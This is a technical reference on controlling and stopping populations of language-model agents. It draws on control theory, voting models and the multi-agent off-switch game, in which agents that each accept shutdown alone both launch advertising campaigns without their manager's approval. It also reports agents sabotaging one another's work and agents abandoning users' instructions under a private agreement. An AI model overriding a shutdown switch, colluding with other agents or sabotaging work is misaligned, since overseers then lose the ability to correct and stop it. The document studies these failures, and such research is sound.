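# Controllability and robustness of populations of language-model agents

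## Language-model agents in groups and where they are used

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. A language-model agent is such a model run in repeated steps, with instructions, a memory and usually tools, so that it can work through a task instead of answering once. Several agents form a population when their outputs become one another's inputs, whether someone designed them as a team or they only meet in the same document or on the same website. The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal, and a population can serve one principal or thousands.

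Anyone who runs or depends on such a population has two practical concerns, controllability and robustness. Controllability is how far, how reliably and with how much effort a given party can move the group to a chosen state, including a complete shutdown. Robustness is how well the group keeps or regains a specified property when members fail, err or turn hostile. Both are hard to judge for language-model agents because the same agent can act differently on two runs and most safety research has looked at one model at a time.

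### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop, turning the model's text into actions and their results back into text. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, files, memory and services. In each turn of the loop, the agent plans, acts and observes the outcome, repeating these steps until the task is complete.

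An agent asked to find an error in a set of invoices works in steps. The model reads its instructions and writes a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds the contents to the model's input text, and the model then writes its next request, perhaps for a calculation. This text is the model's only input at each step. Engineers call it the context, and it contains the instructions, the record of earlier steps and whatever the harness has fetched from storage. An agent's memory is often little more than this running record plus some saved notes.

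An agent may act differently under identical conditions because the model samples its output, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Each step the agent takes is therefore drawn from a range of possible actions with different probabilities, and a single test run shows only one possible sequence of steps.

Two agents can be connected simply by having agent B's harness place agent A's messages in B's context, or by letting both agents read and write files in a shared folder. Either way, text from A appears alongside B's own instructions and can alter everything B does next. If B's answer goes back to A, the two agents form a feedback loop. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that such loops can magnify small deviations. An operator can also run one specification as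 hundreds of separate instances, each with its own context, so a flaw in the specification appears in all of them.

### Three arrangements

Populations differ in who decides which agent reads what. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides this in advance. The insurer Allianz has run one in Australia since July 2025, for claims over food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work while a second agent monitors data security. Others check the customer's cover, look for a storm that matches the claim, search for signs of fraud and calculate a payout. The last agent summarises these decisions for a person, who receives the claim in under five minutes and decides on the payment. For claims below 500 Australian dollars, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* puts the total processing time at less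 than a day, down from about seven days. In such pipelines, often only one agent is active at a time and it receives the whole original request, which Reid and colleagues think leaves little room for misunderstanding.

A team of agents under one operator divides up its work during the task. Typically, a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, splits the task, starts worker agents for the parts and combines their results. Commercial coding assistants already work this way, as does Claude Science, a laboratory workbench from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to R&D World, Claude Science's coordinating agent starts specialist sub-agents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the results reach the user.

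Teams of this kind also do research. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude agents searched DNA data with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of up to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were poor whether or not the researchers put one agent in charge.

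In an open population the agents serve many principals, and no single party chose the members or can instruct them all. The best-documented case is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened to agents in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 active agents, about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments on the site between 27 January and 6 October. The weekly number of active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell to less than a tenth of that. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz traced these to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether an account was autonomous. The number of agents in an open population therefore does not reliably indicate how many independent parties are behind them.

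Much larger open populations may follow. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates and Zuckerberg says Muse accounts have topped*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to join "billions of Muses in a network" (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). That network is still a plan, and the agents would become a population only once something connects them so that they read one another's output.

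Some populations form by accident. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that by mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents, but agents working for different employees encountered each other through shared documents, calendars and code. In an Anthropic experiment inspired by behaviour in real deployment, agents with incompatible tasks sabotaged one another's work on a shared machine.

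### Whether "multi-agent" is the right word

Computer scientists were building multi-agent systems in the 1980s, and some of them think the new field has adopted the name but not the ideas behind it. In the older literature an intelligent agent had to be reactive (it responds to its surroundings), proactive (it takes the initiative towards a goal) and social (it can reason about other agents' goals, and compete or cooperate with them). In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) accept that language models meet the first two conditions but argue that they often fail the third. Developers train each model in isolation to answer users, then script its role with prompts and make it cooperate through an orchestrator or a fixed workflow. Agents mostly take turns or run in parallel without interacting. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works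 that model or discuss asynchronous interaction, while one survey counts more than 1,400 articles in the field. They also object to loose use of the term "emergence", which means group behaviour that the parts do not have on their own. Of more than 60 papers that mention it, only a few define a way to measure it.

The objection applies fully to fixed pipelines. The agents in the Allianz system hand over results in a set order, and calling them a society adds little. The objection also applies to teams in which an orchestrator decides everything the other agents do.

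Other teams are harder to classify. In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and the task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Without assigned roles, the agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the team also processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. The agents did divide the labour, but it is unclear how much this helped. Anthropic thinks that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy", and that current agents work well with another agent that behaves like a tool but struggle when they have to treat it as a long-lived peer.

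The objection mostly does not apply to open populations. Moltbook, for example, has no orchestrator, and its agents have different instructions from different people. However, it is unclear whether all of its accounts are agents.

La Malfa and colleagues note the counterargument that orchestrators and workflows are enough for complex tasks, without social training. This dispute matters less for control and robustness than it seems, because an error can spread through a pipeline even if its agents have no social ability. The definition of a population therefore requires only that outputs become inputs. The complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss, and it applies to every claim that a group did something its members would not have done alone.

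### From the single agent to the group

An individual audit tests one agent or model with no other agents present. It became the normal form of safety testing partly because the first products were chatbots, in which one model answered one user. The standard safety methods (training on human feedback, careful prompts, filters on the output) all act on that exchange, as Bisconti and colleagues observe. Individual audits are also convenient because a developer has the model before release but cannot know what groups its customers will build, and the result of one audit can inform every later deployment. Testing groups takes far more work because the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of interacting agents.

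The value of these audits for populations depends on which properties of the members carry over to the group. Some carry over almost by definition. If no member can send a payment or acquire the means to do so, the group cannot send one either. Confidentiality carries over less reliably, because each agent can respect its own limits on restricted data while their combined outputs reveal it. Accuracy may even improve, since a vote among several agents can cancel individual errors. Conduct is the difficult case, because an audit records how an agent responds to inputs the auditor selected, whereas in a group the other members write many of the inputs. Reid and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

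*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents in assigned roles, both running the same model, on 12 simulated business tasks. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals in situations where US regulators had taken action against real companies, and the other two asked for software. On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, which another model scored against Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Outright refusals received the top score and accounted for part of the gap, which was 2.27 points without them. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals blind also rated the single agents' proposals as more ethical.

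The paper claims only that, in some realistic cases, a single agent behaves well but a team of agents running the same model does not. It leaves open how common such cases are. Their existence is enough to show that a clean audit of one agent does not establish that a group is safe.

### Describing a group: a vote among ten agents

Answering the composition question for a particular group requires a description of what the group is doing, called the population state. It consists of whatever one needs to know about the group now to give the probabilities of what it does next.

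Suppose ten agents vote for A or B, see the result, and vote again. Their individual votes can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. If the agents are interchangeable and have no memory of earlier rounds, the number of votes for A is enough to describe the group's state, which leaves only eleven possible states, from 0 to 10. With memory, the count is not enough, because a group that has fallen from nine votes for A to seven may act differently from one that has risen from five to seven.

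A homogeneous population consists of interchangeable agents. Agents differ only in their model, scaffolding and context, so copies with similar contexts have nearly the same probability of casting each vote, although sampling can still make them vote differently. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same game-building project, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. A mixed population contains agents that differ in model, instructions or tools, and describing its state requires a separate count for each type.

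If seven of the ten agents vote for A, an agent that voted for A sees six of its nine peers voting for A, or 67 per cent, while an agent that voted for B sees seven of nine, or 78 per cent. Under the mean-field approximation, every agent reacts only to the population average, here 70 per cent. If *x* is the share voting for A and *p*(*x*) is the probability that an agent votes for A after seeing that share, the expected share in the next round is *p*(*x*). If *p*(0.7) is 0.8, the forecast is eight votes for A.

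That forecast is rough for ten agents. If each draws its vote independently, the count has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and support for A drops to six or fewer roughly one time in eight. With a thousand agents and the same probabilities, the forecast is 800 votes with a standard deviation of about 13, so support practically never drops below 700. The approximation improves as the group grows, provided that every agent sees the whole group.

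An average can also obscure which agents are open to persuasion. Suppose five of the ten vote A whatever the result, while each of the other five votes A with probability 0.6 after seeing seven votes for A. The forecast is again eight votes for A, but only the second five can be persuaded to vote B.

Real populations depart from the mean-field picture in different ways, depending on how their agents are arranged. In a pipeline, each agent reads the output of particular predecessors rather than an average. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts on Moltbook draw a very large share of the comments. The site can also rank posts by votes. What an agent reads there may therefore be far from typical of what the population writes.

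## What it means to control a population of agents

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer a system with chosen inputs. Under its basic definition, which Liu and Barabási (2015) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a system is controllable only if an operator can drive it from any starting state to any other state in a finite time. In the earlier vote among ten agents, the operator would have to be able to move the count from any value to any other. Simple systems have an exact test for controllability, which can be illustrated with three agents.

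### The rank condition

The test applies to linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the operator's input:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at step t, and u(t) is the operator's input. The weights in the matrix A set how much each number depends on the others one step earlier, and the weights in B set how much the input directly affects each number. Suppose three purchasing agents each hold one number, the price they will bid, and all three prices start at 0.

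After one step the state is Bu(0). After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), and after three it is A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2). The bids are therefore a combination of the columns of B, AB and A²B, whatever the operator sends. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, meaning columns that are not combinations of one another. If the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n, its columns combine into every possible state and the system is controllable. If the rank is lower, the operator can never reach some states, because multiplying by A again yields only combinations of the columns already there. Liu and Barabási credit this test to Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1963.

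In a chain of three agents, the operator sets agent 1's bid, agent 2 copies agent 1's previous bid, and agent 3 copies agent 2's previous bid. The controllability matrix has rank 3. To get bids of 5, 2 and 9 from agents 1, 2 and 3, the operator sends 9, then 2, then 5, and after three steps each agent has its intended bid.

In a star, agents 2 and 3 both copy agent 1, so the rank is only 2. The operator can set agent 1's bid to 5 and the other two bids to 9, but can never give agents 2 and 3 different bids. Someone who edits a single instruction file that identical workers all read faces much the same limitation.

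| Arrangement | B | AB | A²B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Star | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Star in which agent 3 also keeps half its old bid | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, ½) | 3 |

A second input, sent directly to agent 2 or agent 3, would separate the two agents. A difference in memory would also separate them, as the last row of the table shows. If agent 3 adds half of its own previous bid to the number it copies, the operator can send 2 and then 9, which leaves agent 2 at 9 and agent 3 at 10.

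In *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026), a player who tries to steer several learning opponents in a game faces a related difficulty, because any change in the player's strategy affects all the learners at once. One condition that guarantees control is that the player has a strategy that cancels every learner's own drift at the same time.

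### Counting inputs from the wiring

The rank test requires the exact weights in A, which nobody knows for most real networks. We can check structural controllability, a concept from the 1970s, knowing only which nodes influence which. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero weights passes the rank test, and then almost every other choice passes too.

*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) uses this idea to count the independent inputs a network needs. The method finds the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If that set has M links, a network of N nodes needs N − M inputs, or one input if M equals N. The chain has two such links, so it needs one input. In the star, both links start at agent 1, so the set can include only one of them and the network needs two inputs. A hub with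 nine followers needs nine inputs.

They found that the number of inputs depends mainly on how many links each node has, and that the nodes needing their own input tend not to be hubs. According to MIT News, nodes needing their own input made up around 80 per cent of sparse networks, such as those that regulate genes, and around 10 per cent of dense ones, such as networks of neurons.

*Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, a reply from biologists in *Nature*, soon pointed out that researchers can efficiently turn mammalian cells into other cell types, which seems to contradict the 80 per cent figure. Part of the conflict may come from the strict definition of full control, which requires being able to reach every state, whereas a biologist usually wants one particular type of cell.

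*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) challenges a different assumption. The 2011 count assumes that a node changes only when another node or an input acts on it, but real nodes usually have dynamics of their own. Proteins degrade, and neurons return to a resting level. The counting method represents such behaviour as a link from a node to itself. No two self-links share a start or an end, so in a network of N nodes, N self-links form a complete set and a single input is enough, however the nodes are otherwise connected. Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a reason to doubt this use of structural controllability.

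The number of inputs can also understate the work involved. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) notes that when every node has a self-link, the single input connects to all the nodes. Cowan and colleagues show that the input only needs to connect to a smaller set of nodes from which all the others can be reached by following links. For someone who has to gain access to agents one by one, the size of that set matters more than the number of separate signals.

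### Possible and affordable control

Nearly every system is controllable in principle, so Cowan and colleagues consider it more useful to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that steering it takes excessively large inputs. In the star with memory, the gap between the bids of agents 3 and 2 equals the operator's first input times the fraction of its old bid that agent 3 keeps. If agent 3 keeps half, a gap of 1 takes a first input of 2. If it keeps one per cent, the same gap takes an input of 100. The rank is 3 in both cases, but if agent 1 refuses any bid above 50, the operator cannot create the gap when agent 3 keeps only one per cent.

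Reaching a state is also easier than holding it. The chain has bids of 5, 2 and 9 for only one step, because on the next step agent 2 copies the 5 and agent 3 copies the 2. If the operator keeps sending the same number, all three agents end up with it, so the operator can hold only states in which the agents agree. In general, holding several quantities at separately chosen values takes at least as many independent inputs as quantities.

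### What does not carry over to language-model agents

In a linear system, doubling an input doubles its effect, and the effects of two inputs add up. Language-model agents do not respond to text this way. Writing an instruction twice does not make an agent follow it twice as much, and one extra sentence can reverse its plan. The agent's state is also more complex, since it consists of everything in the agent's context rather than a single number.

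How easily an agent can be controlled also depends on the controller's access to it. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a user, or another agent, as a controller that can only add text and observe the output. Someone with access to the model's internals can also measure and adjust the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The company that runs the model may therefore find the same agent easier to control than a customer would.

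The behavior of language-model agents is harder to predict from their network of connections than structural controllability would suggest. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, studied a minimal laboratory game in which ten agents repeatedly chose from a set of meaningless labels and were rewarded for matching a partner. With random pairing and some memory of earlier rounds, Qwen2.5 groups ended in full agreement in all 18 runs with the 7-billion-parameter version and all 18 with the 32-billion version. The 14-billion version also reached full agreement at some point in every run, but ended in agreement in only six. All three versions had the same pairing rule, so the difference must come from how the models respond to what they read. Saab and Abdallah use the classical theory of linear consensus "diagnostically,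 not literally". Contact between two groups makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

The randomness of the agents' output is another obstacle. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys the use of language models in engineered systems such as power grids and robots. Du and Chan recommend that the model only adjust the goals and limits of a fast conventional controller, which keeps the physical system stable. A guarantee for the whole system would also require a limit on how large the model's errors are likely to be. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

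Researchers can still measure control without a formula for the system. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a black box. They try many inputs from a given opening prompt and record which outcomes occur within a set number of turns. An outcome counts as controllable if it is reachable from a large share of opening prompts, for example 90 per cent. If there are N possible outcomes and those with a probability below p can be ignored, the number of runs needed from each opening prompt is the larger of N and log(δ/N)/log(1 − p), where δ is the accepted risk of missing an outcome. For the vote among ten agents, with eleven possible counts and both p and δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives 106 runs from each starting state.

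Cheng and colleagues tested how well single models can be controlled by asking three small ones for stories with a given degree of formality and giving them feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none could produce the whole range of formality. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The test's guarantees hold only for the inputs, opening prompts and measure that the tester chose. A group of models has many more possible states than a formality score has values, so a tester needs a coarse description of the group to make sampling practical.

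### A working definition

These difficulties suggest asking what a particular change would take, rather than requiring that every state be reachable. This reference's own working definition measures how controllable a population is for a given party by the smallest share of agents or messages the party must command to move the population from one stated condition to another, with a stated probability and within a stated time. The smaller the share, the more controllable the population is for that party. Commanding an agent means deciding what it outputs, and commanding a message means deciding what it contains or who receives it.

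Suppose an operator wants at least six of ten agents to vote for A in the next round. Agents the operator commands always vote for A, and each of the others does so independently with probability 0.6. With no agents under command, the operator succeeds 63 per cent of the time. Commanding three agents raises this to 90 per cent, four to 96 per cent, five to just under 99 per cent and six to 100 per cent. The operator therefore needs to command 30 per cent of the agents to be 90 per cent sure of success, 40 per cent to be 95 per cent sure and 60 per cent to be 99 per cent sure. A claim that someone can control a group with a third of its agents means little unless it includes the probability of success. Over several rounds, the operator might need to command fewer agents, because the others may start to follow the commanded ones.

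Research on robot swarms and traffic draws a related distinction. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) defines direct control as giving every agent an input, and indirect control as using a few leaders to steer a larger population that receives no input. Direct control corresponds to a share of 100 per cent in the working definition.

The closest precedent comes from models of human social networks. Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026), in *On a Closed-Loop Controller for the Coevolutionary Model of Actions and Opinions*, look for the smallest set of people a controller must broadcast a message to in order to move everyone from one consensus to the opposite one with probability 1. They measure effort as the number of people targeted, added up over time. Their controller checks the state of the network at intervals and stops targeting a person once doing so is provably unnecessary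 for the change to succeed. In simulations on a contact network of 84 people in a Malawian village, this cut the effort by up to half without slowing the change. On random networks with little structure, it saved only about 5 per cent.

In one model, each person has both an action and an opinion, and the opinions change more slowly. If the controller stops as soon as everyone's action has changed, some people may change back. A language-model agent could similarly revert if its memory is still full of earlier messages. When a state has to last, the definition of control should therefore include how long.

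The definition includes messages because a party can have power over a group without commanding any agent. In Saab and Abdallah's game, groups that mixed four models ended in agreement in 21 of 189 runs when the software paired only agents with similar preferences, and in 78 of 189 when it paired agents at random for the same number of conversations. Whoever sets the pairing rule can therefore make agreement more or less likely, though this does not let them choose which label the group agrees on.

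### Steering, correcting and observing

Steering means moving a population to a chosen state. Correcting means bringing it back after it has gone wrong, and stopping, the most drastic correction, means bringing it to a state in which no agent acts. Observing means working out what state the population is in. A party can have one of these abilities without the others. The owner of a server can switch off a group but may be unable to change what its agents agree on. On an open site, an agent with a large following may be able to steer the discussion but cannot end it. Even if each agent has a stop switch, the whole group may not stop.

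Correction depends on how agents react to feedback. When a story was too formal or too casual, Cheng and colleagues told the model the story's formality score and the score they wanted. The models often overshot the target.

Control theory also tests whether a system is observable, meaning that someone can work out its starting state from its outputs over time. In the chain of purchasing agents, a person who sees only agent 3's bids can work out all three starting bids within three steps, because the earlier bids of agents 1 and 2 pass through agent 3. Agent 1's bids alone reveal nothing about the other two starting bids. The best agent to watch in this chain is therefore agent 3, at the opposite end from the best one to steer. In the star, someone who sees only agent 2's bids never learns agent 3's starting bid. Language-model agents are harder to observe, because a full log of their messages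 may still leave out private notes and instructions that affect what they do next.

### Two hard cases

Controllability differs from predictability. Suppose each of a thousand agents chooses A whatever it reads. Anyone can forecast the result, but a party that wants a majority for B must command 501 agents outright, because none of the others will follow. If no party holds that many, nobody can alter the outcome. (Large groups can also come close to certain outcomes through their interactions, even when their members are undecided on their own.)

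This case shows a weakness in the working definition. The share of agents needed to bring about A is zero, so the definition would count the population as perfectly controllable by anyone, even though A would have happened anyway. A party therefore controls the choice between A and B only if it could bring about whichever one it chose. By that standard, nobody controls these thousand agents, except perhaps a developer who can replace the model they all run on.

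Unpredictable groups may be easier to control. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange meaningless labels until they agreed on one. When all 24 agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and began with empty memories, the winning label depended on chance, so no observer could have predicted it. But someone who controlled a few agents from the start might well have been able to choose it.

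Controllability also differs from alignment, which concerns whether agents pursue what their principal wants. A group may do what its principal wants today and still be impossible to redirect when the principal's wishes change. A group that obeys every instruction is highly controllable, but it will also obey someone who steals the principal's password.

A population that a few agents can steer is harder to judge. Minegishi and colleagues also mixed eight agents from each of three models of different strength, and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label at the start. In all seven model families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. With Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 78 per cent of the runs, although its agents made up a third of the group. When the three models came from different families but were nearly the same size, the result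 was close to chance. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so other agents' labels have less effect on what they say.

The game is minimal and its labels have no meaning, so these percentages may not apply to groups that do real work. But they show that the effect of influencing a given share of agents depends on which agents they are. A party that fills the memories of eight agents has a good chance of setting the group's label if they are the eight strongest, but little chance if they are the eight weakest.

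How controllable a population is therefore always depends on who is trying to control it. An operator who holds the influential agents can steer the group easily, but an attacker who takes over those agents can steer it just as easily. Spreading influence more evenly would make the group harder for an attacker to steer. It would also make it harder for the operator to steer, unless the operator has some other means of control, such as the power to change every agent's instructions at once.

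## Whether a group can be stopped when each member can

A stop switch on every agent may not be enough to stop a group, because an agent's response to its switch can depend on what it expects the other agents to do. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues defined the term more broadly, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under their definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair safety measures such as a broken shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. The models and tests below mostly concern turning agents off.

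### The off-switch game

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the off-switch game, in which an agent can benefit from letting a human overseer switch it off. The agent is considering an action but is unsure how much it is worth to the overseer. It can act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. If it waits, the overseer, who knows the action's value, either approves the action or switches the agent off. Both receive the action's value if it happens and 0 if it does not.

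Suppose an agent is about to email all of a shop's customers, and thinks the email is equally likely to earn 4 or lose 2. Sending it is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. An overseer who never makes mistakes would approve the email only if it would earn 4, so waiting for approval is worth 2 on average. The agent does best by waiting because the overseer knows which outcome the email would have and the agent does not.

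Real overseers make mistakes, so in the game the overseer approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/r)/(e^(u/r) + 1), where r measures human error. The overseer is almost always right when r is close to 0 and decides almost at random when r is very large. With r = 1, the overseer approves an action worth 1 in 73 per cent of cases and an action worth −1 in 27 per cent.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when the agent waits (r is β in their notation). If its belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if

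|μ| ≤ σ²/2r

With σ = 2 and r = 1, the limit is 2. An agent with μ = 1.5 waits, one with μ = 2.5 acts without asking, and one with μ = −2.5 switches itself off.

The limit comes from comparing waiting with acting. Waiting helps when the overseer blocks a harmful action and hurts when the overseer blocks a good one, so the expected gain from waiting instead of acting is the average of −u times the probability of blocking. That probability is e^(−u/2r) divided by e^(u/2r) + e^(−u/2r), and the divisor is the same for u and −u. Multiplying a normal distribution by e^(−u/2r) lowers its mean by σ²/2r and leaves its width unchanged. Gains and losses therefore cancel when the new mean is 0, at μ = σ²/2r. For negative μ, the calculation is a mirror image, with switching off in place of acting.

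### Why one agent may already fail

Under the same formula, an agent can easily lose its reason to wait. As it learns what its overseer wants, σ shrinks. If σ falls from 2 to 1, the limit falls from 2 to 0.5, and the agent with μ = 1.5 stops waiting and acts. This does little harm if the agent has learned correctly, but an agent that is wrong about what people want can become equally certain, and will then attribute any objection to human error. An agent also has less reason to wait if it believes the overseer is careless, since doubling r halves the limit.

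The game also lasts only one decision. Suppose instead that it lasts 100 rounds, and the agent can take action A, worth −1, or action B, worth 1, without knowing either value. It proposes A, and the overseer tells it to switch off. The agent now knows that A is bad, but it might still gain from B in the other 99 rounds, so it has a reason to ignore the order. Letting the overseer reply "not that one" solves this, because an order to switch off then implies that B is not worth trying either. Asking the overseer also has no downside in the game. If each question takes up the overseer's time, the agent does better to ask only about the decisions it is most unsure of.

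### From one agent to several

With several agents, the best choice for one may depend on what the others choose. Agrawal and colleagues therefore look for pure Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent chooses at random and none expects to do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to wait, and if no agent in any equilibrium prefers acting or switching off to waiting. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off, which is the game's version of an individual audit.

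If the agents' payoffs add up, a group of individually corrigible agents is also corrigible. Suppose two agents manage separate repairs, and doing both is worth u₁ + u₂. The overseer picks each combination of repairs with a probability proportional to e^(value/r). Because e^((u₁+u₂)/r) is e^(u₁/r) times e^(u₂/r), the chance of approving repair 1 does not depend on what happens to repair 2. Agent 2 adds the same amount to the total whether agent 1 acts, waits or switches off, so agent 1 can ignore agent 2's contribution when choosing. The proof extends to any number of agents. If each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, the only pure equilibrium is for all of them to wait.

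With other payoffs, an agent's decision depends on its marginal contribution, which is how much its action adds when the other agent acts anyway. If both actions together are worth f(u₁, u₂), agent 1's marginal contribution is z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂. According to the paper's marginal contribution principle, agent 1 waits while agent 2 acts exactly when agent 1's belief about z would make a single agent wait. With additive payoffs, z is u₁, so nothing changes. Suppose instead that σ and r are both 1, which makes the limit 0.5, and that acting together earns a bonus of 0.15. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when it is alone but acts if the other agent does, because its mean marginal contribution is then 0.55.

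Agrawal and colleagues call the additive result "knife-edge" because such small departures can break it. The general guarantee is that fragile, but a particular group may tolerate larger departures. In this example, an agent with μ = 0.1 would still wait, and it would act only if the bonus exceeded 0.4.

### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager or scrap it. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40 per cent of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60 per cent, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Human error r is 1, and each agent knows what the other believes. Each cell of the table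 contains agent 1's expected payoff followed by agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 also waits if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so both agents are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only pure equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone. If both had waited, agent 1 would have expected 0.39 and agent 2 would have expected 0.40, which is more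 than either expects when both launch.

Each agent launches because, if it waited, the manager could run the other campaign alone. Agent 1 expects a loss of 0.48 if campaign 2 runs alone, but only 0.10 if both campaigns share the budget.

The marginal contribution principle gives the same result. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit is half the variance, or 0.16, so agent 1 launches. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it launches too. The failure does not depend on both agents being close to the individual limit of 0.5, as they are here. With the same budget split, both launching is an equilibrium whenever the expected gain and loss are above 0.3.

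If the manager were more reliable, with r at 0.4 instead of 1, the two limits would rise to 0.4 and 0.9, and each agent would wait even if the other launched. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than the alternatives, because it would only give the manager more options.

### How much depends on the premises

The theorem proves only that, for some payoffs and beliefs, agents that are individually corrigible are not corrigible as a group. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining payoffs and call it the norm, but they put the supporting plots in an extended version of the paper.

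In the game, launching a campaign means overriding the manager's switch. If the advertising software requires the manager's approval for every launch, the agents can't override the switch and the problem disappears. The result therefore matters most for agents with enough access to launch a campaign without approval.

The analysis of non-additive payoffs covers only two agents, and it is unclear whether larger groups would fail more often or coordinate more easily. The analysis also considers only pure equilibria, and with the 40/60 budget split, some beliefs produce none. The group is then not corrigible, because all agents waiting is not an equilibrium, but it does not meet the paper's formal definition of incorrigible either.

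The agents also choose at the same time and cannot communicate. In the advertising example, the outcome can depend on who chooses first. If agent 1 chooses first and cannot change its choice, it does best to wait, because agent 2 then expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching, so it waits too. If agent 2 chooses first, both campaigns launch. Communication could help agents agree to wait, but it could also help them agree on something worse. Agents have abandoned their users' instructions under a private agreement.

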